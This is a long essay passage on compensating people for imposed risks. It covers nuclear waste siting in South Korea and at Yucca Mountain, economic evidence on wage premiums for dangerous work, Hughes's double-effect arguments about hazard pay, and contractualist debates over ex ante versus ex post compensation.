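South Korea eventually found a willing host for nuclear waste after a failed first attempt. In 2003 the head of Buan county offered an island without his residents' agreement, and months of violent protest followed. The government then dropped spent fuel from the plan and looked for a site only for less radioactive waste. A law passed in 2005 promised the host 300 billion won (about $290 million), regular fees and the headquarters of the state nuclear company. It also barred the government from building a spent fuel store in the host area.

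Four places competed to host the repository. Each held a referendum in November 2005, and the one with the highest support would be chosen. Gyeongju won with 89.5 per cent of voters in favour, and the repository opened there in 2015.

The size of the payment can't fully explain Gyeongju's vote. The 300 billion won was a one-time payment of roughly $1,000 per resident, less than half of what the lowest Swiss offer would have paid each year. But the money went to the city, the waste was less dangerous than spent fuel, and residents knew that their vote would be decisive. Gyeongju already had nuclear reactors, so many residents knew the industry and some worked in it. Competition may also have helped by making the repository look like a prize. The government changed so much at once that we can't tell which change mattered most.

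Opponents complained that officials had campaigned for a yes vote and that suspiciously many people had voted by absentee ballot. A tenth of Gyeongju's voters voted against the repository but got it anyway.

### People who do not exist yet

The 1987 law that invited volunteers to host the temporary store also named Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate for a permanent repository. The law offered Nevada $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if the state gave up its right to object. Nevada refused the money and formally objected in 2002, but Congress overruled it.

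Most of the people whom the repository could harm had not been born. *Nuclear Storage Conundrum* (2007) explains that Congress wanted to store the waste deep underground, undisturbed for thousands of years. McShane reports Shrader-Frechette's argument that future generations can't consent to this because they don't exist, and that living Nevadans strongly opposed it. Shrader-Frechette also points out that the law entitled victims of radiation from the site to only partial compensation. Future victims would therefore have had no say and no advance payment, and any compensation after the harm would not have covered their whole loss.

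The safety rules for the site also treated generations differently. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency limited the dose to people living near Yucca Mountain to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years, and to 100 millirem a year after that, up to a million years. People living then could legally receive more than six times the dose allowed for people today. This resembles the double standard for nuclear workers, except that no one could cite a wage to justify it.

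In principle, we could pay future people through a fund. If $1,400 earned 3 per cent a year above inflation, it would grow in 300 years to about $10 million, the value of one statistical life. Economists reverse this calculation when they "discount" future costs, so a death in 300 years counts as a loss of only $1,400 today. Shrader-Frechette objects that discounting can make deaths from leaking waste seem to cost almost nothing.

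Discounting a future death compensates nobody unless someone sets the money aside. American electricity users paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into a Nuclear Waste Fund, but the fund was for finding and building a site, not for compensating people near it. A compensation fund would have to survive wars and changes of government, and someone would still have to work out whom the waste had harmed. That is hard to imagine over 300 years and much harder over 10,000.

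But future people will face risk from the waste even if Yucca Mountain stays empty, because the waste already exists. Ho (2023), a federal appeals judge, noted in a ruling on temporary storage that work on the permanent repository had stalled while waste kept building up at power plants. *Nuclear Storage Conundrum* reports that more than 161 million Americans lived within 75 miles of a place where waste was stored. Whatever the government does, it exposes future people, whom it can't ask or pay. The best argument for burying the waste at Yucca Mountain would be that it endangers them less there than anywhere else.

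## Whether dangerous jobs do pay more, the evidence from 1998 to 2026

Any extra pay a roofer gets for danger is included in her wage, not offered as a separate sum like the one a company offers a village for taking waste. Economists have to infer the amount by comparing what different people earn, and they still disagree about what the comparison shows.

Their usual method is a wage regression, which compares workers who are as alike as the data allow except in how dangerous their jobs are. A typical one has the form

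ln(*w*) = *α* + *βX* + *γr* + *ε*

Here *w* is a worker's wage and *r* is her risk of being killed at work. *X* is the other things that affect pay, such as age, schooling and union membership, and *β* is how much each one affects it. *α* is a baseline, and *ε* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The premium is *γ*. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the wage, *γ* is roughly the proportion by which pay rises when risk rises by one unit.

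*Risk without reward* (Dorman and Boden, 2021), a critique of these studies, gives an example in which an added 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death raises pay by 2 per cent, or $1,000 a year for a worker on $50,000. Most studies find a positive premium, but their estimates of its size vary widely. *Randomized Safety Inspections and Risk Exposure on the Job* (Lee and Taylor, 2017) reports published values of a statistical life from $1 million to over $23 million, with most between $5.2 million and $13 million.

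### How the comparison can mislead

The premium for dangerous work can be hidden in wage data if abler workers choose safer jobs. Suppose danger adds 10 per cent to wages, so that an average worker could earn $20 an hour in a safe job or $22 in a dangerous one, and an abler worker could earn $30 or $33. The abler worker is better off to begin with, so she takes the safe job at $30, while the average worker takes the dangerous one at $22. An economist who can't observe ability would conclude that danger lowers pay by $8 an hour.

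Controlling for schooling and experience removes only some of this error. Lee and Taylor cite a study by DeLeire and colleagues in which accounting for such sorting raised the estimated value of a statistical life by about $9 million. Sorting can also work the other way. If sure-footed people become roofers, their real risk is lower than the average for roofers, and they may accept less extra pay than others would.

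Economists also measure risk badly. Dorman and Boden describe a 2013 study in which Viscusi sorted 126,000 workers into 50 industries and 10 occupations and assigned everyone in the same group the same risk. A roofer whose employer provides harnesses would be assigned the same risk as one whose employer doesn't. Random errors of this kind usually make a premium look smaller than it is. In *Compensating Differentials for Gender-Specific Job Injury Risks*, Hersch (1998) found that women received a premium for the risk of injury when she used women's own injury rates, but found no premium when she used the overall rate for each industry.

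The death counts have a bigger gap, because they leave out diseases caused by work. Injuries killed just over 5,000 American workers in 2018, while Dorman and Boden think work-related diseases kill between 26,000 and 72,000 a year. Suppose disease kills ten workers for every one killed by an injury. If the same jobs cause both kinds of death, workers are accepting about ten times as much risk for their premium as the studies assume, and the value of a statistical life falls to roughly a tenth of the published figure. If instead the jobs with the fewest fatal injuries cause the most disease, the studies have mistaken some of the most dangerous jobs for the safest. Nobody has good enough records to say how disease deaths are spread across jobs.

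Even the deaths that officials do count differ widely. Scotton and Taylor (2011), in *Valuing risk reductions*, classified American workplace deaths from 1992 to 1997 and found that 41 per cent involved transport and about 19 per cent involved violence, mostly homicide. Falls, machinery and other traditional accidents accounted for less than 40 per cent. They found evidence that wages respond differently to the risk of homicide than to other risks, but warned that some of their results were fragile. Lee and Taylor mention another study, which found that people who drive for a living get no premium for the risk of a fatal crash.

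Dangerous industries may also pay well for reasons unrelated to danger. An oil refinery has expensive equipment and can make a large profit per worker, so it may pay everyone well, including its accountants. If refineries have more fatal accidents than warehouses, this higher pay can look like hazard pay in a regression. For this reason, some economists doubted that the premium existed, including Leigh (1995) in *Compensating Wages, Value of a Statistical Life, and Inter-industry Differentials*.

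### Adding the industry back in

The best-known attempt to correct for these differences is *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited* (Dorman and Hagstrom, 1998). Dorman and Hagstrom used the 1982 round of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. They accounted for the usual facts about each worker and also for facts about the worker's industry, such as value added per worker, which is the value of each worker's output minus the cost of materials. They also tried several measures of the risk of death and injury.

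Dorman and Hagstrom found a substantial premium when they left out the industry variables, but when they included them, the only discernible premium went to union members. According to Dorman and Boden, it was smaller than the average premium that Viscusi and his co-authors had found in the same data. Non-union workers probably had a negative premium, meaning that those in more dangerous jobs earned less than similar workers in safer ones. This suggests that some employers offer jobs that are both more dangerous and worse paid, and that people take them because they can't get better ones.

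A defender of the premium could reply that these controls remove too much. If mining is dangerous throughout, the danger is part of why miners' pay differs from other people's, and a control for the characteristics of mining may absorb some of a real premium. This is a serious problem when the risk figures are averages for whole industries. Even so, whether a premium appears depends on which controls the economist picks, and wage data of this kind can't show which choice is right.

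### Who receives less

Viscusi himself has found large gaps between Black and white workers in extra pay for risk. In a 2003 study that Dorman and Boden summarise, the percentage increase in pay that Black workers received for greater fatal risk was slightly less than 60 per cent of the increase white workers received. For non-fatal injuries, it was just under two-thirds. The gap was wider in dollars because Black workers earned less to begin with. For example, if a white worker earning $50,000 received 1 per cent more for a fatal risk, or $500, a Black worker earning $40,000 would have received less than $240 for the same risk.

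Viscusi attributed the gap to discrimination by employers, not to Black workers caring less about their lives. Dorman and Boden agree that the second explanation is absurd, but they think rejecting it casts doubt on the whole method. If the premium paid to Black workers doesn't reveal how much they value safety, it is hard to see why the premium paid to white workers should.

The gap for Mexican immigrants is larger. Hersch and Viscusi studied it in 2010, and Viscusi and Nick Marquiss updated the work in 2020 with much the same method. In the update's figures for 2007, ten more deaths a year per 100,000 workers were associated with about 2.9 per cent more pay for workers born in the United States and about 4.6 per cent less for Mexican immigrants. On a wage of $30,000, that is $870 more for a US-born worker and $1,380 less for a Mexican immigrant. The figures for 2015 were almost the same.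 In the 2010 study, Mexican immigrants who didn't speak English did worse than those who did. This fits the idea that people can't bargain over dangers nobody has explained to them, but it also fits the idea that workers who don't speak English have few other employers to choose from.

These estimates are less certain than they look. Both studies assigned the same risk level to every worker in an industry, so workers in the same industry don't provide independent evidence about danger. When Hersch and Viscusi allowed for this in 2010, most of the relevant results were no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them.

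Low-paid workers also seem to receive less extra pay for risk. Dorman and Boden report a 2010 study in which Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak followed about 2,000 workers as they changed jobs. For the same increase in risk, the percentage premium was almost 50 per cent higher in the top quarter of earners than in the bottom quarter. If low earners got 1 per cent on $20,000 and high earners 1.5 per cent on $60,000, the premiums would be $200 and $900. The figures are compatible with two explanations. Kniesner and his colleagues reasoned that people buy more safety as they get richer. Dorman and Boden suggest instead that only good jobs pay extra for danger.

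In most of the research, the pay premium for risk differs between union and non-union workers. In 2003 Viscusi and Joseph Aldy reviewed ten American studies that compared the two groups, and nine found a larger premium for union members. Several found no significant premium for non-union workers, or a negative one.

### When jobs are scarce

Mill thought employers needn't pay extra for unpleasant work if enough people were desperate for a job. Bender and Mridha (2011), in *The Effect of Local Area Unemployment on Compensating Wage Differentials*, tested a version of this idea with survey data on 42,429 workers in American cities between 1996 and 2001. They let the pay premium for the risk of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day vary with the unemployment rate in the worker's own city.

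Their results imply that a worker facing the average risk, about six such injuries a year per 100 workers, earned roughly $520 extra a year for it. In a city with no unemployment, this premium would have been about $1,140. Each additional percentage point of unemployment reduced it by about $140, so it reached zero when unemployment was 8.14 per cent. About one worker in twenty lived in a city with unemployment above that level.

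Unemployment reduced the premium for risk much more among non-union workers. On average they received about $95 a year for the risk of injury, compared with about $1,230 for union members. At zero unemployment, the percentage premiums for the two groups would have been nearly equal. As unemployment rose, the non-union premium shrank quickly and disappeared at a little under 5 per cent, while the union premium hardly changed. The average unemployment rate in the sample was 4.4 per cent, so by this estimate many non-union workers were getting almost nothing for danger even in what economists considered good times.

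Bender and Mridha's statistics have the same weakness as those on immigrants, because everyone in a city shares one unemployment rate. When Bender and Mridha adjusted for this, almost none of their results remained statistically significant. They considered the adjustment too strict, and it does not change their best estimates, but other data would have to confirm the pattern before anyone could rely on the 8.14 per cent figure.

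The pattern might help to explain why non-union workers fared poorly in Dorman and Hagstrom's data, since American unemployment was close to 10 per cent in 1982. It also fits what happened in the Covid-19 pandemic, when many jobs suddenly became more dangerous and everybody knew it. In a survey that Dorman and Boden cite, 30 per cent of people working outside their homes had received a raise. Brookings Institution researchers found that none of 13 large retailers that were doing well out of the pandemic kept up hazard pay throughout its first eight months. On average the payments stopped at the end of May 2020, when the infection was still spreading and millions of people were looking for work.

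### Surprise inspections

Ordinary wage regressions compare people who ended up in different jobs for unrecorded reasons. Lee and Taylor instead studied random inspections that made some workplaces safer. From 1987 to 1997 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, sent inspectors without warning to randomly selected plants in 20 dangerous manufacturing industries. Plants had to correct most violations within 30 days. If wages include payment for danger, pay at the inspected plants should have fallen behind pay at similar uninspected plants.

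Pay fell when inspections made plants safer. In data on 65,700 plants, inspections cut deaths by about 1.4 a year per 10,000 production workers, half the usual rate in those industries. Production workers' hourly pay was 2 to 3 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. In one version of the calculation, each 1 in 10,000 reduction in risk was associated with a wage 20 cents an hour lower. That is $400 over a 2,000-hour year, which implies a value of a statistical life of $4 million in 1997 dollars, or $5.7 million in 2016 dollars. Benefits such as health insurance also fell, and including them raised the figure to $9.4 million. The version of the study published in 2019 gives a range of $8 million to $10 million.

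Several checks support the result. Pay at the two groups of plants had not differed significantly before the inspections. The pay of managers and office staff, whom most safety rules don't affect, did not change significantly afterwards, so the plants weren't cutting everyone's wages to cover their costs. Inspections at one plant had no visible effect on pay at others nearby.

Lee and Taylor then ran ordinary wage regressions on the same plants and got values of a statistical life ranging from less than $50,000 to more than $100 million. This spread casts doubt on the older research, even though their own estimate falls within its usual range. If the standard method can give such different answers for the same workers, its agreement with a better method in other studies may partly reflect which results economists chose to publish.

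Their design also has weaknesses. Inspections reduced the output of production workers by about 10 per cent, and firms may have paid them less because they produced less, not because their jobs were safer. The estimates changed little when Lee and Taylor controlled for productivity, so this explanation is less likely but still possible. The fall in deaths is also hard to measure. Because a fatal accident triggers its own inspection, they excluded plants where someone had died before the random inspection. The inspected plants therefore started with no recorded deaths, and their safety record could only improve relative to other plants. Earlier research had found that inspections reduced non-fatal injuries by only 15 to 22 per cent. If deaths fell by 20 per cent instead of 50, the same cut in wages would imply a value of about $14 million, not $5.7 million.

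The study also bears on the market-efficiency argument. The average plant lost about $165,000 a year in productivity after an inspection and saved about $22,000 in wages. By this estimate, the wage premium was real but much too small for firms to gain by making the improvements themselves. Viscusi could answer that the improvements were worth less to the workers than they cost, though that assumes the workers knew how dangerous their plants were.

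### The same deckhand in a more dangerous season

Kurt Lavetti studied fishing crews in the Bering Sea off Alaska, where a deckhand's chance of dying changes from season to season. This let Lavetti compare the same person's pay at different levels of danger. The comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between workers, such as strength and skill, which can otherwise hide the premium for risk when more able people take safer jobs.

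But a dangerous season may also be miserable. If a deckhand gets an extra $2,000 to fish in winter storms, part of it may be for the risk of drowning and part for being cold, wet and exhausted. Comparing the same deckhand's pay across seasons doesn't separate the two. In a different study of Alaskan crab fishermen, Schnier and colleagues (2009) estimated the value of a statistical life at about $5 million in 2016 dollars, according to Lee and Taylor. Alaskan fishing is a favourable case for the theory, since everybody in the trade knows that people drown.

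### The dispute in January 2026

In January 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency had stopped estimating the monetary value of lives saved when it set limits on two common air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. The agency would count only what the limits cost companies. To explain where the old values came from, the newspaper said that studies show workers demand higher wages for a greater risk of death. Its example was lumberjacks who get an extra $1,000 a year for a 1 in 1,000 risk.

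The statistician Andrew Gelman objected to that explanation in a blog post, *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*. He wrote that Dorman's work had convinced him there was no evidence for the claim, and that he thought the lumberjacks were made up. A reader cited the studies by Lavetti and by Lee and Taylor in response. Gelman replied that he might be wrong, and that he would have accepted an article that also quoted someone on the other side.

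Later replies, some evidently by Dorman, narrowed the disagreement. He raised the problem of bad weather in Lavetti's study, but said that a premium in Alaskan fishing wouldn't surprise him, because the risks are vivid and capable deckhands are scarce. He had only glanced at Lee and Taylor's paper, but he wanted to know whether inspections had affected all wages or mainly those of new recruits. He also wanted case studies of plants where an inspection had led to safety improvements and then to lower pay. He complained that economists report one average when the differences between workers are the most interesting part.

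These are good questions, but they set a high standard. A randomised medical trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows how, and Lee and Taylor's study of randomly chosen inspections is similar. Case studies would help show whether pay fell because the plants became safer. Even without them, the random choice of plants gives a better reason to believe in a premium than anything available when Dorman and Hagstrom were writing.

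Thomas Kniesner and Viscusi, who defended the wage evidence in a 2022 review, can also point to better data. Since 1992 the US government has counted every fatal workplace injury and checked each one against at least two documents. Some studies now follow the same worker from job to job, which controls for lasting differences in ability. But a person who moves from a warehouse to a sawmill changes her employer, her hours and her prospects along with her risk, so differences between industries remain a problem. In 2024 Kniesner, Viscusi and Ryan Sullivan applied the idea to the armed forces in *The Military VSL*.

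The dispute about wages doesn't settle what the Environmental Protection Agency should do about smoke. If Gelman is right, the agency's old figure was poorly supported. But leaving deaths out of the calculation amounts to valuing them at zero, and no wage study supports that either. One of Gelman's readers worried that dismissing the research would help a government that already ignored inconvenient numbers. Another replied that people don't need a better number to point out that the existing one is poorly supported.

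### What the evidence supports

There is probably a premium for danger on average, at least among production workers in American manufacturing. Lee and Taylor provide the best evidence. Dorman and Boden themselves accept that some workers receive ample extra pay for risk, while others receive too little or none. The claim of "no evidence" was therefore too strong. The size of the average premium is much less certain, and a figure from factories in the 1990s may not apply to care workers or delivery drivers today.

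There is little evidence that the premium reaches the worst-placed workers. Black workers, Mexican immigrants, low earners, non-union workers and people in cities with high unemployment all appear to get a smaller premium, and some appear to get none. Nearly all of these findings come from ordinary wage regressions, so critics who distrust the method can't rely heavily on them, as Dorman and Boden acknowledge. But economists who use the method to show that workers receive compensation should also accept its findings about who misses out. A breakdown of Lee and Taylor's inspections by race, immigration status or union membership would settle the matter, but nobody has published one yet.

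Wage regressions alone can't show whether the premium is large enough, but Bender and Mridha's figures allow a rough check. Their "value of an injury", about $52,000, is the combined yearly premium of 100 workers who suffer about six injuries between them, so the premium comes to about $8,400 per injury. According to Dorman and Boden, a worker whose injury keeps her off work for a week or more loses about 20 per cent of her earnings for at least ten years, and workers' compensation replaces less than a fifth of the loss. At the average wage in Bender and Mridha's sample, her uncompensated loss is at least $52,000. The premium would cover such losses only if no more than about one injury in six were that serious, and at that rate nothing would be left to compensate for pain.

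Some workers may still consider the money sufficient. One of Gelman's readers quoted the journal of William Brewer, who visited a Californian mercury mine in the early 1860s. The mine paid men $20 a day to clean the chambers where mercury vapour condensed. Brewer wrote that three or four days of this ruined many of them for life, but the wages always attracted more men. The danger was obvious and the pay was very high for the time. An economist with good data would have found the wage premium that the theory predicts, but that would not have shown whether the owner was entitled to send men in for $80, the pay for four days' work.

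The same problem arises in a milder form at the plants Lee and Taylor studied. Inspectors found violations in nearly 60 per cent of their random visits, so some of the extra pay that later disappeared had compensated workers for illegal hazards. Paying operators 20 cents more an hour did not exempt a plant from OSHA's requirement to guard its machines. A person can accept every estimate of the premium and still think the law was right about this. Anyone who argues that the operators should have been free to take the 20 cents needs to show that they knew about the danger and could have worked somewhere else.

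## Newer arguments about hazard pay and advance payment, 2012 to 2025

Suppose the machine operators did know about the danger and could have worked somewhere else. Some philosophers think this is enough to make the work ethical. The economist Benjamin Powell and the philosopher Matt Zwolinski took a similar view in a 2012 article about sweatshops. According to Hughes (2018), in *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb*, they hold that informed consent is enough to make dangerous work ethical. If they are right, extra pay matters only because workers won't agree without it, and no particular amount is required.

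Other writers on business ethics wanted to add conditions about the terms of the job, such as fair hazard pay or better protection, while Hughes added one about the job's purpose. He argued that an employer normally may not offer a dangerous job if extra pay is the only reason anyone could have for taking it over a safer one, even if the worker is well informed and the pay is fair.

### Truffles in a storm

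Hughes compares two deliveries. In Luxury Delivery, a couple staying in a mountain cabin have forgotten the truffles for their dinner. There is a storm, and the road up has sharp curves, steep drops and no guardrails. A courier with plenty of work on safer routes will come only if the couple pay 50 per cent more than the usual fee. In Emergency Delivery, a clinic on the same mountain has run out of medical supplies, and a courier asks for the same extra 50 per cent.

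Both couriers face the same danger for the same money, but the clinic's courier could have another reason to go. She may want to help the patients, and may ask for the extra pay because it would be unfair to take such a risk without it. Hughes compares her to someone who will join a camping trip only if there is coffee every morning. The coffee is a condition of going, not the reason for it. The truffle courier has no reason besides the money, so Hughes concludes that she takes the risk as a means of earning the premium.

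This matters because of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is harder to justify a harm someone intends than one they only foresee. The usual example compares a pilot who bombs a munitions factory, knowing some civilians will die, with one who bombs civilians to spread terror. Hughes extends the doctrine to risk. A factory's smoke may endanger its neighbours, but the owner doesn't need them to be in danger. A researcher who puts a tiny dose of a toxin in the water supply to study its effects needs people to be exposed, even if she hopes nobody falls ill.

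Hughes defends the doctrine with Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means. He takes this to rule out treating them in ways they couldn't rationally agree to. People with plans for the future have to stay alive to carry them out, so Hughes infers that they can't rationally agree to risk death as a means to anything except preventing death. On his view, the truffle courier therefore wrongs herself by accepting the job, and the couple act wrongly by inviting her to.

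Many people doubt that anyone can wrong herself, so Hughes offers another argument that doesn't assume this is possible. People who make an agreement jointly intend what each of them will do under it. If the couple and the courier both understand that she is coming only for the premium, and that the premium is for the danger, then the couple also intend her to face danger as a means of earning the premium.

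### The exceptions

Hughes allows two exceptions, in which employers may offer hazard pay as an inducement because workers probably need it for a very great good. If the job could kill them, that good must be saving a life, as when they have no other way to feed their families. If the job could only injure them, the good can be fulfilling a clear duty, such as paying for a child's medical care. University fees don't qualify, because parents can see to their children's education without risking their own health.

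The other exception covers jobs that workers have a good reason to prefer apart from the premium. They may value the skill involved, belong to a family that has fished for generations, or want to do work that society needs. A mine that produces gemstones prized only as status symbols would not qualify if the miners could support themselves in safer jobs using similar skills. Hughes thinks the company must leave the stones in the ground if it can't make the mine safe enough to recruit people without hazard pay.

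Roofing passes Hughes's test because people need roofs and a roofer can take pride in her skill. But Hughes also argues that an employer can't justify leaving out an expensive safety measure by paying workers more. Under Viscusi's reasoning, a firm may leave out a $2,000 guard rail if each roofer would accept $1,000 to work without it. On Hughes's view, the firm must install the rail, because money is the only reason anyone could have to prefer the roof without one.

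His own example comes from the American tree care industry, where firms pay contract climbers a higher daily rate for climbs that their regular climbers won't attempt. Regular climbers use the same skills, so skill can't explain why contract climbers take the more dangerous work.

Hughes would let employers weigh the cost of a safety measure in three situations: when workers need hazard pay to meet basic needs, when the measure does so little that workers would not mind going without it, and when it would put a socially necessary industry out of business. He points out that American law is already similar. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld limits on cotton dust, which causes a serious lung disease, although the industry had argued for a cheaper standard. He leaves open whether the law should ban the jobs he considers wrong.

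### Does the courier want the danger?

If the storm clears just after the couple agree to the price, the courier drives up a dry road, delivers the truffles and collects the full fee. Her plan works without any danger, whereas the researcher would have no study if the toxin never reached the water. This suggests that the courier only foresees the risk. She earns the money by delivering the truffles, and the storm just explains why the price is high.

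Hughes could reply that the extra 50 per cent is explicitly for the danger, but the couple pay it to get their truffles and would have been happier without the storm. His description better fits a nuclear plant that paid workers for each millirem they received. Unlike most hazard pay, that would give workers a reason to seek exposure.

His account also treats similar motives very differently. He sees no intended risk when the couple drive up the same road in the same storm to start their holiday, but on his account the courier acts wrongly if she makes the drive to pay for a holiday of her own. It is hard to see why it should matter so much whether the holiday is at the top of the road or bought with the fee.

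The exception for desperate workers is also awkward. It would let a gemstone company hire miners who would otherwise go hungry, but not miners who could get by working in a shop. Hughes also requires valid consent, fair pay and reasonable precautions for the desperate miners, and refusing them work they need to survive would be cruel. But they are also the least able to refuse the company's offer, which is why Shrader-Frechette worried about them most. Powell and Zwolinski could add that the better-off miners lose something too if the company withdraws an offer they wanted.

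The rule about safety measures is easier to defend and may not need the doctrine of double effect. Shrader-Frechette's points about workers' ignorance and lack of alternatives support the rule regardless of anyone's intentions, though they are much weaker where workers are well informed and have other job options.

### Research volunteers and lobster fishermen

Medical ethicists had long applied a stricter standard to research than most people apply to jobs. They generally held that payment can't justify exposing healthy volunteers to danger, and that a study with no medical benefit for its subjects must offer some benefit to society. In the 1990s, for example, chemical companies paid healthy people to swallow a pesticide, hoping to persuade regulators to relax the limits on residues in food. By the ethicists' standard, these studies were unethical no matter how much the companies paid.

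The bioethicist Alan Wertheimer objected that nobody asks this of employers. He described lobster fishing as a dangerous job without much social value, and argued that whether it exploits the fishermen depends partly on how much they earn. He reasoned that if money and consent can justify exposing fishermen to danger, they can also justify exposing research subjects to it.

Hughes (2020), in *Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement*, agrees that the same standard should apply to research and dangerous jobs but draws the opposite conclusion, that dangerous jobs also need social value. He rejects several proposed differences between them. Research is not always more dangerous, since American fishing workers died at a rate of about 100 per 100,000 in 2017, and the risks of factory chemicals can be as hard to understand as those of an experimental drug.

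Hughes gives the example of researchers who pay healthy people to have CT scans, which slightly raise their risk of cancer. If the scans could lead to better medicine, a volunteer can take part for that reason and accept the money as fair compensation. If the researchers know that the study has no such value, the volunteers have only the money to gain, and he thinks the researchers use them merely as means. His argument covers only serious risks, and it excludes studies whose medical benefits to the subjects roughly match or exceed the risks. It is especially demanding for safety trials of new drugs, because researchers need to expose people to the risk in order to study it.

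The worthless CT study seems wrong for the simpler reason that it raises people's risk of cancer and produces nothing useful. Lobster fishing produces food people enjoy. Hughes doesn't think ordinary enjoyment is enough, but a lobster fisherman might also value his skill or his family's trade, so it isn't clear that the job fails Hughes's test. Anyone who thinks enjoyment is enough can keep a weaker version of the rule for research and still allow lobster fishing.

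### Judging before the harm or after it

Airlines can't ask everyone under a flight path for consent. Contractualism is a moral theory we can use to try to work out what airlines owe the people they can't ask. In the version T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. To test a principle, we compare the strongest complaint any one person would have against it with the strongest any one person would have against the alternatives.

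Different people's complaints can't be added together. In Endörfer's example, killing Bob would spare ten million people slight discomfort. Killing him would be wrong because his complaint is much stronger than any one of theirs.

Contractualists disagree about how to measure a complaint when there is only a chance of harm. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a one in a million chance of losing an arm gives someone a very small complaint. Ex post contractualists look at what will foreseeably happen. If it is almost certain that somebody will lose an arm, that person has the full complaint for a lost arm, although nobody yet knows who it will be.

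Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes a case by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau that favours the ex post view. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can remove it, but doing so would give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury from the mine. Each labourer has only a 1 per cent chance of being injured, so in advance each has a complaint a tenth as strong as yours. The ex ante view therefore lets you leave the mine where it is. Most people would probably disagree, because one labourer is going to be badly hurt and it seems irrelevant that nobody knows which, as in Broome's case of the sealed box.

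A case by Johann Frick supports the opposite conclusion. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is time to make only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Every child has better prospects with the second vaccine, and Frick thinks we should choose it. But about 1,000 children would then die, and each of them would have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg, so on the ex post view we should choose the first.

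Scanlon first defended the ex post view and later accepted the ex ante one. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that considers both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they had to live under.

### Jeb's fifty cents

In March 2025, Endörfer argued that the ex ante view gives the wrong answer about compensation. He imagines that Jeb, the Amish farmer, has lost his left arm to falling debris. Of the ten million people in Jeb's position, we should expect about ten to suffer such an injury. If $500,000 would fully make up for the loss, the people who benefit from air travel could pay $500,000 to each victim or $0.50 to everyone under the flight paths. Either way, the expected cost is $5 million.

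Before any accident, both schemes are worth $0.50 to each person at risk. Someone who doesn't mind risk itself has no reason to prefer one to the other, so an ex ante contractualist can't favor paying the victims. If the advance payment rises to $1, everyone has a reason to prefer it. The contractualist would then have to say that once Jeb has received his dollar, nobody owes him any more compensation for his arm. Endörfer thinks this would be callous, even if Jeb had chosen the advance payment himself.

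The ex post view avoids this result because, on that view, whoever loses an arm has a strong complaint unless they are compensated. Compensation also makes the view less restrictive than its critics have supposed. Once the victims are fully compensated, the strongest remaining complaint belongs to the people who would have to give up flying, so air travel is permissible.

Defenders of the ex ante view could say that people have a duty to help Jeb, apart from any compensation. Endörfer replies that if this help only means stopping the bleeding and driving him to hospital, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. If the help is worth about $500,000, the ex post contractualist can rely on the same duty to make flying permissible, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage, that it forbids less.

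Another reply is that people under the flight path would be afraid of losing an arm and getting nothing for it. Endörfer answers that people live with one-in-a-million risks all the time without much fear, and that a slightly larger advance payment could compensate for whatever fear they have.

The reply from risk aversion is more promising, because most people would want more than $0.50 to give up a guarantee of $500,000. Endörfer again answers that the advance payment could be increased, for example to $10,000. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion. He argues that contractualists should look at what each contributor pays, not at the total. But if 100 million passengers shared the bill, each would owe $1,000 instead of five cents, and could reasonably object.

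His argument doesn't need such a large payment. About $1.30 would be enough for someone who has $550,000 and cares equally about a given percentage change in her wealth however rich she is. That would cost each passenger only 13 cents.

Finally, the passengers could do both, paying everyone $0.50 in advance and each victim $500,000 afterwards. Endörfer points out that this package is worth $1 in advance, so an unconditional payment of $1 is just as good by the ex ante standard, although the victims would again get nothing beyond that $1.

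These answers seem sound, but the ex post view has a similar difficulty. Even if all ten million people would rather have $2 now than a guarantee of $500,000, the view requires the guarantee for the sake of whoever gets hurt. That overrides what everyone wants, including the future victims, which is what economists objected to in Broome's argument.

The roofer's $3 an hour is an advance payment, like Jeb's fifty cents. But she agreed to her job and may expect to gain from it, whereas Endörfer deliberately chose an example in which the people at risk gain nothing. His objection therefore applies more clearly to people who voted against a nearby waste site than to a roofer with other job offers.

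### Paying in advance into a pool

Cai (2022), in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, had already argued that society may impose a risk only if anyone harmed is guaranteed enough compensation to reduce the harm to a reasonable extent. This is less than the full compensation Nozick described. Cai also holds that everyone who benefits from the risk should share the cost, and uses this principle to argue for social insurance.

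Song (2019), in *Regarding a Risk-Pooling System of compensation*, defends a common pool like the one Handfield and Pisciotta describe, funded by the expected cost of each risk. The airlines would put in $5 million, and Jeb would receive $500,000. If only six people were hurt, the pool would keep the leftover money for a year in which fourteen were hurt.

Under this scheme, the airlines pay in advance, but victims receive money afterwards, much as with workers' compensation insurance. But pools and guarantees work only for harms that money can repair, and many dangerous jobs and technologies also kill people.

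### When the harm can't be repaid

Endörfer considers the case in which the debris kills Jeb. Death cannot be compensated, so no guarantee can answer Jeb's complaint, and no passenger would suffer anything as bad from having to stop flying. Endörfer accepts that air travel should then be prohibited unless there is some special justification for allowing it.

He limits this conclusion to cases where somebody will almost certainly suffer such a harm. When that is less certain, even an ex post contractualist may treat a small chance of death as less serious than death. If ten million people each face a one in a million risk of death, the chance that at least one dies is over 99.99 per cent, but if only a thousand people face it, the chance is about 0.1 per cent.

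Endörfer also says that a harm is foreseeable when each of *n* people faces a risk of about 1/*n*, but this is a lower threshold than near certainty. If a thousand people each face an independent risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one victim is about 63 per cent. Each person's risk would have to be about three times as high for that chance to reach 95 per cent.

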